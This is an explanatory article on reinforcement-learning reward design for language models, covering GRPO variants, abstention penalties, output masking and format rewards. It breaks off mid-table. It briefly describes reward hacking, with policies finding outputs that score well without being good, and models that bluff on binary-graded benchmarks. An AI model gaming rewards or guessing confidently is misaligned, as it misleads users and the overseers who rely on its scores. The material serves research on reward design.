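# Constraining Output Format and Rewarding Abstention in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models

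## How rewards shape what a language model says, and when guessing pays

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a system makes attempts, receives a number called a reward for each one, and changes so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, in most cases, has also practised imitating good answers. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on answers it produces itself. The choice of reward determines much of what the model ends up producing.

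Seemingly minor decisions about rewards can greatly affect what a language model learns to say. These include whether a correct answer in the wrong layout should earn less than one in the right layout, whether the model may reply "I don't know", and how much reward that reply should earn. A bonus for layout can reward text with no content, and too high a reward for "I don't know" can produce a model that gives no other reply. How widely the model varies its answers during training also matters, because a reward can only reinforce a good answer that the model has produced.

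### Text as a series of choices

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe this process in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token added. The only randomness comes from the model's choice of token, whereas a game-playing program has to deal with an opponent or dice. The text ends when the model picks a special end marker or reaches a length limit.

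Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible outputs of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish, so training can sample only a tiny fraction of them.

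During training, the policy samples several complete outputs, called rollouts, for a prompt. A scorer rates each rollout, and an optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in high-scoring rollouts become more probable and those in low-scoring rollouts less probable. The scorer may be a reward model, a separate network trained to stand in for human judges. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it is a program that compares a final answer with the known solution or runs code against tests.

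*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, or 512 rollouts in all, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. Even this expensive run produced only about 5.3 million rollouts, far fewer than 10^500.

Nobody shows the model a correct solution during this loop, so if no rollout for a question is correct, a reward for correctness has nothing to reinforce. For this reason, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, checked whether base models could answer correctly at least once in eight tries before asking what reinforcement learning could do for them. Sampling outputs other than the ones the policy already prefers is called exploration.

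### Scoring a rollout against its group

A raw reward of 1 says little by itself. On an easy question nearly every rollout earns it, while on a hard question a single 1 is valuable information. Training methods therefore work with the advantage, which is how much better a rollout scored than some baseline. Older methods trained a second network to supply the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 and which has become a standard choice for RLVR, saves that expense by comparing rollouts for the same prompt with each other:

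advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model generates eight rollouts for one maths question, two correct and six wrong, with rewards of 1 and 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, so a correct step in a wrong solution becomes less likely along with the mistake.

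A variant called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", drops the division and uses the reward minus the mean. The two methods compare as follows for groups of eight:

| Correct rollouts | Standard deviation | GRPO: correct / wrong | Dr. GRPO: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 0.433 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.500 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.331 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.125 / −0.875 |
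| 0 or 8 of 8 | 0 | no advantage | no advantage |

Liu and colleagues, who proposed the variant, object that the division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. In the table, it multiplies the advantages of the even group by 2 and those of the seven-to-one group by 3. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, goes further and says GRPO responds most strongly to prompts that are almost decided. That is true of the one odd rollout, whose advantage is −2.65, but not of the group as a whole. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that for right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one group equals its standard deviation times the contrast between its correct and its wrong rollouts. Without the division, the multiplier is the standard deviation squared. For the same contrast, even groups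 therefore count most either way, but the division narrows the gap. A seven-to-one group carries about 66% of the weight of an even group under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO.

Unanimous groups, in which the rollouts are all right or all wrong, provide no learning signal under either method. For a question that the policy gets right with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. At a 5% success rate and eight rollouts, that probability is 66%. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates.

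Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the length of the rollout. Standard GRPO averages the loss over a rollout's tokens, so each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty that each token gets in a 100-token wrong answer. When Liu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics with GRPO, its outputs kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers.

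There is less evidence of a gain in accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared the variants using a one-billion-parameter model and grade-school mathematics. After 80 steps, Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs with different random seeds, and the standard method reached 52.6%. Dr. GRPO's average lead of about one point is smaller than the 1.5-point difference between its two runs. Eighty steps is too short a run to settle the question, but the result gives little reason to expect the choice of variant to make up for a badly designed reward.

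A higher sampling temperature flattens the token probabilities, which makes rollouts more varied, and a lower one sharpens them. A KL penalty lowers the objective as the policy's distribution moves away from a reference model's, which discourages large departures from earlier behaviour. Liu and colleagues leave it out because they argue that it mainly keeps the policy near the kind of text on which a learned reward model is accurate, and a program that checks answers doesn't depend on staying near such text. Guo and colleagues kept it for R1-Zero, with a small coefficient of 0.001. Reward shaping adds terms to the reward to speed up or steer learning, for instance when correct answers are too rare to learn from.

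### The price of a wrong answer

Suppose now that the policy has another option and may abstain, for example by replying "I don't know". Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −λ, where λ (lambda) is the wrong-answer penalty. If the policy's answer to some question is right with probability p, the expected reward for answering is

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ.

Abstaining earns 0 for certain. Answering is therefore worth more only when

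p > λ/(1 + λ).

If a policy has probability p = 0.6 of answering correctly and the penalty for a wrong answer is λ = 1, the threshold for answering is 0.5. Answering has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so the policy does best to answer. At λ = 3 the threshold is 0.75 and the expected reward is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the policy does best to abstain, even though its knowledge is the same. At λ = 9, answering is the better choice only if p is above 0.9. At λ = 0 the threshold is zero, and any answer with some chance of being right is better than abstaining.

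The threshold is the difference between the rewards for abstaining and being wrong, divided by the difference between the rewards for being right and being wrong, so the específic values 1 and 0 aren't essential. A designer who wants to avoid negative rewards can give 1 for a correct answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for an error, which sets the same threshold as λ = 3. Under GRPO the two schemes produce identical advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or rescaling. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the scheme with λ = 3 gives advantages four times as large.

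C. K. Chow derived this rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. Under Chow's rule, a system rejects an input whenever the chance of error exceeds a limit that depends on the relative penalties for rejections and errors. With the rewards above, that limit is 1/(1 + λ), which is the same threshold expressed as a chance of error instead of a chance of being correct. Learning theorists later studied learners that must guarantee accuracy instead of weighing errors against rejections. In 1988 Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan studied learners that must never misclassify anything but may say "I don't know", provided they don't say it too often. "Knows what it knows" learning, introduced by Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh in 2008, likewise requires accuracy whenever the learner makes a prediction and limits how many times it may decline.

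Chow's rule assumes that p, the probability of a correct answer, is known. A language model does not store this number explicitly, and a trainer can only estimate it from the fraction of rollouts that succeed. The rule describes the best behaviour for a given set of rewards, but whether training produces that behaviour is an empirical question.

### Why binary grading favours guessing

Most tests of language models set λ to zero, usually by default. They give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring helps explain why models still state plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations.

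Suppose a question has a finite number of plausible answers, at least one of them correct, and that wrong answers and abstentions both score zero. Whatever the test-taker believes, the probabilities it assigns to those answers add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability above zero. The best guess therefore always has a higher expected score than abstaining, and even a guess with no chance of being right does no worse. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students bluffing in exams that don't penalize wrong answers. Under this kind of scoring, a model that signals its uncertainty correctly will rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

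They trace the origin of false statements to an earlier stage, when the model learns to predict text. Facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people, can't be worked out from other facts. They expect the model at that stage to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once. Later training could in principle teach it to abstain on those, but the scores developers use to compare models count against abstaining. Of ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a ten-point scale, and the scale's wording suggests that an honest "I don't know" may get fewer points than a fair answer with factual errors.

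They propose stating the penalty for mistakes in the question. Each prompt would include an instruction such as "Answer only if you are > t confident" and explain the scoring, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a loss of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. This reverses the threshold rule, because the designer chooses the confidence target t and derives the penalty λ from it. Targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9 (the 2025 text mistakenly prints 2 for the 0.75 target). There are precedents in human exams, including India's engineering entrance test and earlier versions of the American SAT. If the penalty is hidden, its value determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores better. Stating the target allows a single model to do well at every target by adjusting how often it abstains.

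Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version of the argument, with experiments, in *Nature* on 22 April 2026, under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They now use the term "open rubric" for a question whose scoring is stated. They ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without mentioning scoring and then with an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers would count.

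| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, best guess requested | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, best guess requested | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the first round, o4-mini has higher plain accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it makes nearly four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini has a coverage (the share of questions it answers) of 36.8% and a conditional accuracy (the share of those answers that are correct) of 43%, against 97.4% and 21% for o4-mini. When both models are instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its low first-round accuracy came more from abstaining than from a lack of knowledge. It still answered too often for a penalty of 1 point per error. With that penalty, its first-round answers would have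 earned −4.8 points per hundred questions and o4-mini's −56.2, while answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 0.

In a second experiment, from February 2026, Kalai and colleagues added a simple safeguard to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model generates two answers, judges whether they agree, and abstains if they don't. When no scoring rule was stated, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy for all four models. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, and a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised every model's score, including Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard because, although they abstained more as the stated penalty rose, they still did so far too rarely.

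So a model can be told the penalty for an error and still respond to it poorly. The experiments changed the prompts and scoring but did not train a model on the new penalties. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users seldom state a confidence threshold, so a model that behaves well when given one may not do so in ordinary conversation.

### Abstention inside a training group

Exams and training are still closely linked, because the usual RLVR reward is itself a binary grader. For example, Liu and colleagues gave 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If two of eight rollouts in a group are correct, two abstain and four are wrong, the mean reward is 0.25. Before any division by the standard deviation, the abstentions and the errors all have an advantage of −0.25, so the update makes both less likely.

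A ternary reward gives abstentions their own value. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, the mean of the same group falls to −0.25. Relative to that mean, correct rollouts score +1.25, abstentions +0.25 and errors −0.75, so the update reinforces abstaining on this question, though less than answering correctly. An abstention earns 0, so it beats the group mean exactly when the mean is negative, which happens when the accuracy of the rollouts that answer is below the threshold λ/(1 + λ). Here that accuracy is two in six and the threshold is one half. If five of the six answers had been correct, the mean would have been +0.5 and the update would have discouraged abstaining.

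If all eight rollouts abstain, their rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so the group doesn't move the policy in any direction, including back towards answering.

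## Masking invalid outputs: a strategy game and grammar-bound text

An output mask sets the probability of every disallowed choice to zero before the policy samples. It is the strictest way to restrict a model's outputs, because the policy cannot produce a disallowed one. With a format reward, such as the one DeepSeek gave R1-Zero for using the right tags, the policy can still produce output in the wrong format, but it loses the reward when it does.

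Masks were common in game-playing programs before researchers applied them to language models. Such a program picks from a fixed list of every action the game ever allows, most of which are invalid at any given moment. In the video game Dota 2, the list has 1,837,080 entries. They include buying an item, which is invalid when the player lacks the gold.

### How a mask changes the update

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) explained why training still works when a rule outside the network overrides some of its choices. The network gives each action a score called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The mask replaces the logit of an invalid action with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000. This makes the action's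 probability practically zero and keeps the valid actions' probabilities in the same proportions to one another.

In their example, a policy has four actions, each with a logit of 1.0. The third action is invalid, and the policy chooses the first, which earns a reward of 1. The policy gradient is the direction to change the parameters to raise the expected reward. Here its estimate is the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability. With a softmax, this gradient is 1 − p for the chosen action's logit and −p for each other logit, where p is the probability of the corresponding action.

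| | Action 1 (chosen) | Action 2 | Action 3 (invalid) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient without mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient with mask | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The mask therefore redistributes probability and also stops the update from changing the invalid action's logit, so the policy never learns to avoid that action.

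The policy gradient theorem, which these training methods rely on, requires the action probabilities to be differentiable functions of the parameters. Masking meets this requirement because, in any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The masked gradient is therefore a valid policy gradient for the masked policy, not for the network's original one.

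### Masks compared with penalties

The usual alternative to masking is to let the policy choose invalid actions and subtract points when it does. Huang and Ontañón compared the two approaches in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The policy earned 1 point for each resource a worker harvested and another for bringing it back to base. To do anything, it first had to select a map square containing a unit it could command. There were usually two such units, so a random selection was valid 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map but about 0.35% of the time on a 24×24 map.

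The mask covered only the choice of unit and attack target, so some other invalid commands were still possible. The penalties were 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point per invalid action. Each run lasted 500,000 steps, and the scores below are from the end of training, averaged over four random seeds.

| Map | Best score with a penalty | Score with the mask | Score after removing the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
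| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

With the mask, the policy found its first reward within 0.05% to 0.08% of the run on every map, or 250 to 400 steps. With penalties, it took 0.40% to 3.43% of the run on the three larger maps and never learned to harvest there. Policies with a penalty of 0.01 or 0.1 almost stopped selecting invalid units on those maps but still scored 1 point or less. The 1-point penalty gave the worst results because, according to Huang and Ontañón, it discouraged exploration.

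Masked training slowed on larger maps, but only modestly compared with the collapse under penalties. Reaching a score of 40 took 8.7% of the run on the smallest map and 18.4% on the largest, which has 36 times as many squares.

Huang and Ontañón also trained policies with the mask and then tested them without it. These policies kept part of their skill and far outscored the penalty-trained ones on the three larger maps, though the best penalty setting did better on the smallest map. On the 16×16 map, the mask-trained policies selected an invalid unit in about 165 of 200 steps. This fits the four-action example, in which the masked update did not lower the invalid action's logit. A policy trained with a mask will therefore probably need it in use as well.

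A last variant, called naive masking, samples from the masked probabilities but computes the update from the unmasked ones. In the example above, the policy would sample from the third row of the table and apply the gradient in the second. Naive masking scored about as well as proper masking on most maps and better on the smallest. But the policy changed far more between updates, and on the largest map it needed 49% of the run to reach a score of 40.

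### How masks distort text

For a language model, the rule is often a grammar, a formal description of which strings are valid. A grammar might describe JSON, a data format built from named fields, or list the permitted labels in a classification task. In grammar-constrained decoding, a program checks at every step which tokens could still lead to a valid string and masks the rest. Top-p sampling, a common setting, also masks tokens, but it removes improbable tokens instead of those that break a rule.

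If π is the model's probability for the next token and Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens at that point, the masked probability of an allowed token is

π_G(token | text so far) = π(token | text so far) / Z(text so far).

The result is a valid output, but not a fair sample of the model's valid outputs. A fair sample would follow the model's own distribution over complete outputs, restricted to the valid ones:

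p(output | prompt, grammar) = p(output | prompt) / p(any valid output | prompt).

The two differ because the mask only checks whether a valid ending exists after a token, and not how probable the model considers that ending. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact correction. If h is the probability that the model, writing freely from some point, will end with a valid string, the fair probability of the next token is

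π(token | text so far) × h(text so far + token) / h(text so far).

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example of how large the error can be. A model writes five binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the grammar accepts only 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. All 17 are equally probable under the model, so each should appear 1/17 of the time. But the mask allows both digits at the start, so the model starts with 0 half the time and then has to continue with zeros, which gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. With the correction, h is 17/32 at the start and 1/16 after a 0, so the probability of starting with 0 is 1/2 × (1/16) / (17/32) = 1/17.

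*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with words. A model about to describe something that went well gives most of its probability to words such as "great" and "huge", which the grammar forbids. Among the improbable words that remain, "real" is slightly more probable than "major". Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, picks "real" and ends up with "real disaster" instead of "major success".

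Suppose the only valid outputs are "real disaster" and "major success". The model gives "real" a probability of 0.03 as the first word and "major" 0.02. It gives "disaster" a probability of 0.01 after "real", and "success" 0.5 after "major". The mask rescales the first-word probabilities to 60% and 40% and forces the second word, so "real disaster" has a probability of 60%. Without the mask, the model gives "real disaster" a probability of 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003 and "major success" 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Sampling from the unmasked model and keeping only valid outputs would therefore produce "major success" 97% of the time.

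*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024) named and formalized this distortion. Discarding invalid outputs and trying again would give a fair sample, but it is too slow when valid outputs are rare. The paper instead proposes a method that starts as ordinary masking and approaches the fair distribution as it draws more samples. The method lowers its estimate of h after each invalid continuation, as *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains. Beam search, a simpler remedy, keeps several partial outputs and extends the most probable ones. All of these methods require extra computation on every query.

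### GrammarRL: training a model for its grammar

Tuccio and colleagues move that overhead into training. Their method, GrammarRL, needs no correct answers for its training inputs, but each prompt contains between 1 and 20 worked examples. The policy starts as a copy of a pretrained model with a small set of trainable weights added, and a frozen copy of the original model is the scorer.

For each input, the policy samples three outputs under the grammar mask. A fourth candidate comes from a beam search of width three under the same mask, which lets the policy learn from a high-probability output that sampling might miss. The scorer rates all four candidates the same way.

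The frozen model then scores each candidate without the mask, in two directions:

- The direct reward is the average log-probability per token of the output given the input.
- The reverse reward is the average log-probability per token of the input given the output, under a prompt that swaps their roles.

Removing the mask for scoring matters because masked probabilities don't show when the mask has forced an unlikely word. After "real", "disaster" has a masked probability of 1 because no other word is allowed, but its unmasked probability in the example above is only 0.01.

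The reverse reward is included because the direct reward can favour outputs with little content. In one task, the model translates English into glosses, which are written labels for the signs of a sign language. For one test sentence, greedy decoding with the frozen model began with THE, which had a probability of 0.82. The grammar then allowed only glosses beginning with those letters, so the model had to complete THEREFORE-DESC using tokens to which it assigned very low probabilities.

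Beam search avoided this trap, but it replaced three content words with the generic gloss X and dropped others. Its output scored 11 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, yet its direct reward was −1.02, almost the same as the reference translation's −0.98. The reverse reward reflected the missing words, because the frozen model could hardly reconstruct the sentence from an output full of Xs. After training, the policy's own output for this sentence scored 80 on BLEU.

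The total reward divides each part by its typical spread within a group, so that neither dominates through scale alone, and mixes them with a weight w, normally 0.5:

reward = (1 − w) × direct / σ_direct + w × reverse / σ_reverse.

Each candidate's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other three. Tuccio and colleagues chose this leave-one-out baseline over GRPO because their groups are small and mix sampled outputs with a beam-search output. With four candidates, this advantage equals 4/3 of the difference between the candidate's reward and the group mean. Dr. GRPO uses the same difference without the 4/3 factor.

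The update raises the log-probability of candidates with positive advantages and lowers that of the others, with a KL penalty (coefficient 0.02) relative to the frozen model. These log-probabilities are again unmasked, although the candidates were sampled with the mask, a combination Huang and Ontañón called naive masking. This is useful here because the unmasked log-probability of an output is its masked log-probability plus the sum of log Z over its tokens, so reinforcing a good output also moves probability from forbidden words to allowed ones along its path. But training was less stable with this combination in the game experiments, and Tuccio and colleagues did not run a comparison with the masked gradient.

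Training took 1,000 steps, which ran for 5 to 18 hours on a single H100 processor. The trained model uses greedy decoding under the mask. Tuccio and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama model on gloss translation, classifying scientific abstracts into a two-level hierarchy, and extracting names of people, places and organizations. They scored the last two tasks with F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers it finds. All scores below are out of 100.

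| Task and model size | Frozen, greedy | Frozen, beam search | GrammarRL, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glosses, 1B | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| Glosses, 3B | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| Glosses, 8B | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| Abstracts, 1B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| Abstracts, 3B | 44.2 | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| Abstracts, 8B | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| Names, 1B | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| Names, 3B | 68.1 | 81.9 | 81.2 |
| Names, 8B | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

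GrammarRL beat greedy decoding in all nine settings, by 9.8 points on average. The largest gain, 22.8 BLEU, was for the smallest model on glosses. GrammarRL also beat beam search on glosses and abstracts, using about a third of the computation per query. On names, beam search with the frozen model scored higher at every size. Tuccio and colleagues call this lead slight, which is accurate for the two smaller models, but the gap at 8B is 7 points. They trained each configuration only once, so the gain of 1.0 point on abstracts at 1B could easily be chance.

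They also compared the 1B model with methods that draw ten samples per query and reweight or select among them. On abstracts, the best of these methods scored 44.2, while GrammarRL scored 40.0 in the same comparison. On glosses, none of the sampling methods did meaningfully better than greedy decoding.

Training with either reward alone can lower the score below the untrained model's. On abstracts at 1B, the direct reward alone gave 28.8 and the reverse reward alone 30.9, compared with 38.4 for the untrained model. On names at 8B, the reverse reward alone lowered the score from 75.2 to 59.7. The errors help explain why. At 1B, a policy trained only on the direct reward left blank 23.7% of the name fields that should have had an entry, compared with 8.6% for the frozen model, because a blank field is always valid and usually probable. With only the reverse reward, this fell to 2.1%, but F1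 was lower still, plausibly because the policy filled fields that should have been blank or entered the wrong names.

The equal mixture was the only version that improved on the frozen model in every case, though it was not always the best. At 8B, the direct reward alone reached 86.1 on names and the reverse reward alone reached 62.2 on abstracts, both clearly above the mixture. A developer without labelled data could not tell which to choose, so the mixture is the sensible default. Changing the grammar also requires retraining.

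### The dispute over strict formats and reasoning

If a strict output format makes a language model reason worse, fewer of its rollouts in reinforcement learning are correct, and training has less to reinforce. But most of the evidence on whether strict formats harm reasoning comes from models that have already finished training.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the dispute by comparing free-form answers with structured ones on several models. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4o-mini scored 94.6% with free-form answers, 87.0% in JSON mode (which guarantees valid JSON), and 91.7% under a mask enforcing an exact JSON layout. On classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat free text, probably because it narrowed the possible answers.

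One of their findings points to a cause other than the format itself. In a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model committed to an answer before doing any reasoning.

On 20 November 2024, the company .txt published a reply, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. The company makes software for structured generation, so it has a commercial interest in the question. Kurt objected that the free and structured prompts differed. One structured prompt told Llama-3-8B "You must use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. With better prompts that showed the required layout, masked output scored 78% against 77% for free output on mathematics, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on a puzzle about tracking swapped objects.

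These gains are small, and the 4-point gain on the last-letter puzzle is only six questions out of 150. The method of extracting answers had a much larger effect. The same recorded free-form replies to that puzzle scored 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% when a second language model extracted the answers, and 61% with a looser pattern.

Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, confirmed Kurt's result for Llama-3-8B but found that GPT-4o-mini did much worse with structured output on the swapped-objects task. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 95.1% in free text and 89.8% under a JSON mask. With three examples, it scored 92.7% and 65.9%. But the free and structured versions still had different instructions, so the mask may not have caused the drop.

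In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from that of enforcing it by testing requests with and without a mask. Across six open-weight models, three reasoning benchmarks and four formats, average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it. The request accounts for 4.2 of the 5.8 percentage points lost, and the mask for the other 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format that showed a significant effect, 36 showed it with the request alone.

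This is the best evidence that the prompt causes most of the loss, but some masks caused large losses that the averages don't show. On competition mathematics in JSON, the mask increased the loss from 6.8 to 12.7 points for Qwen3-32B and from 11.9 to 22.8 for SmolLM3-3B. Among newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost almost nothing with or without the mask. GPT-5.4 nano handled format requests well, but lost 59 points on mathematics when a mask enforced XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training had covered structured output only in JSON.

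Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) are more favourable to masking in *Constrained Decoding*. They prove that if the reasoning is already fixed and the mask allows the correct answer, masking cannot make that answer less probable, because each step divides its probability by Z, which is at most 1. In the earlier example, the mask raises "major success" from 1% to 40%, although a fair sample would give it 97%. So a mask can distort the distribution and still improve on unmasked decoding, provided every invalid output counts as wrong.

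Their experiments are consistent with the proof. On the last-letter puzzle, they gave six Qwen models the same reasoning with and without a mask on the final answer. The mask, which also required exactly four letters, raised every model's accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points. Part of the disagreement with Lee and colleagues comes from scoring. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if their program can't extract it, so preventing bad formatting raises the score. Lee and colleagues try to recover badly formatted answers, which removes most of that advantage and leaves the effect on reasoning.

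The proof does not cover a mask that applies while the model is still reasoning. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh et al., 2025) gives a theoretical reason for caution about such masks. If the grammar allows only "0" or "1", the model has to answer in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no such model can decide, for networks of every size, whether a route leads from one point to another, but a model that can write out intermediate steps can. *CRANE* therefore lets the model reason freely and applies the grammar only to the answer, which improved accuracy by up to 10 points on symbolic reasoning tests.

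An answer in a valid format can also be wrong, particularly if it comes from a small model. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this "wrong answer, valid schema". *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) compared five models on 14 tasks and found that masks removed the structural failures but left errors of meaning. The extent of these remaining errors depended on model size.

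Reasoning first and formatting afterwards has the most consistent support. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely, then reformat the answer in a second pass. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2, but the method used roughly twice as many tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) does both steps in a single pass by switching the mask on only when the model signals that it has finished reasoning. This adds 5 to 20 tokens and generally beats both the two-pass method and masking from the first token.

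## DeepSeek-R1 and the reward for using the right tags

Unlike an output mask, a format reward works only if the policy learns the format. The best-known example is the reward DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint of the paper by Guo and colleagues, describes it in detail.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a base model, without first having it imitate good answers. Each prompt asked for reasoning first and an answer second, with the reasoning between opening and closing "think" tags and the answer between "answer" tags. Fixed rules then computed

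reward = accuracy reward + format reward,

with equal weight on the two parts. The accuracy rule is the usual RLVR check. For a maths problem, it reads the final answer from a specified place, such as a LaTeX box. The format rule pays for putting the reasoning inside the think tags, which separates it from the answer and makes it easier to study. DeepSeek set no rules for the content of the reasoning because it wanted to observe how the model's reasoning would develop.

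The model therefore earns a separate reward for using the tags but not for using the box. However, a correct answer outside the box may earn nothing, because the program can't find it.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because it had observed that they are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning that the policy finds outputs that score well without being good. Retraining a reward model also takes a lot of computation and complicates training. DeepSeek did use learned reward models to make R1, the successor to R1-Zero, more helpful and safer in general use. But it added preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

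During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The combined reward can therefore work, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the format reward.

### A hard problem with no correct answer

Suppose each part of the reward is worth 1 point, and the policy produces eight rollouts for a problem that is too hard for it. None is correct, but two use the tags properly, so those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. These are the same rewards as in the earlier GRPO example with two correct answers, so the two well-formed rollouts get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58.

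Here, though, the only useful thing the policy can learn from the update is the format. The update makes every token in the two well-formed rollouts more likely, including the tokens of their faulty reasoning. Without the format reward, all eight rollouts would have scored 0 and the group would not have changed the policy.

Reducing the format reward does not help in this group. If it is worth 0.1 points, GRPO's division restores the same advantages, whereas under Dr. GRPO they would shrink to +0.075 and −0.025. Under GRPO, the size of the format reward starts to matter once the group contains a correct answer:

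| Group of eight | Format reward | Correct | Well formed, wrong | Malformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 correct, 2 well formed but wrong, 6 malformed | 1 | none | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Same group | 0.1 | none | +1.73 | −0.58 |
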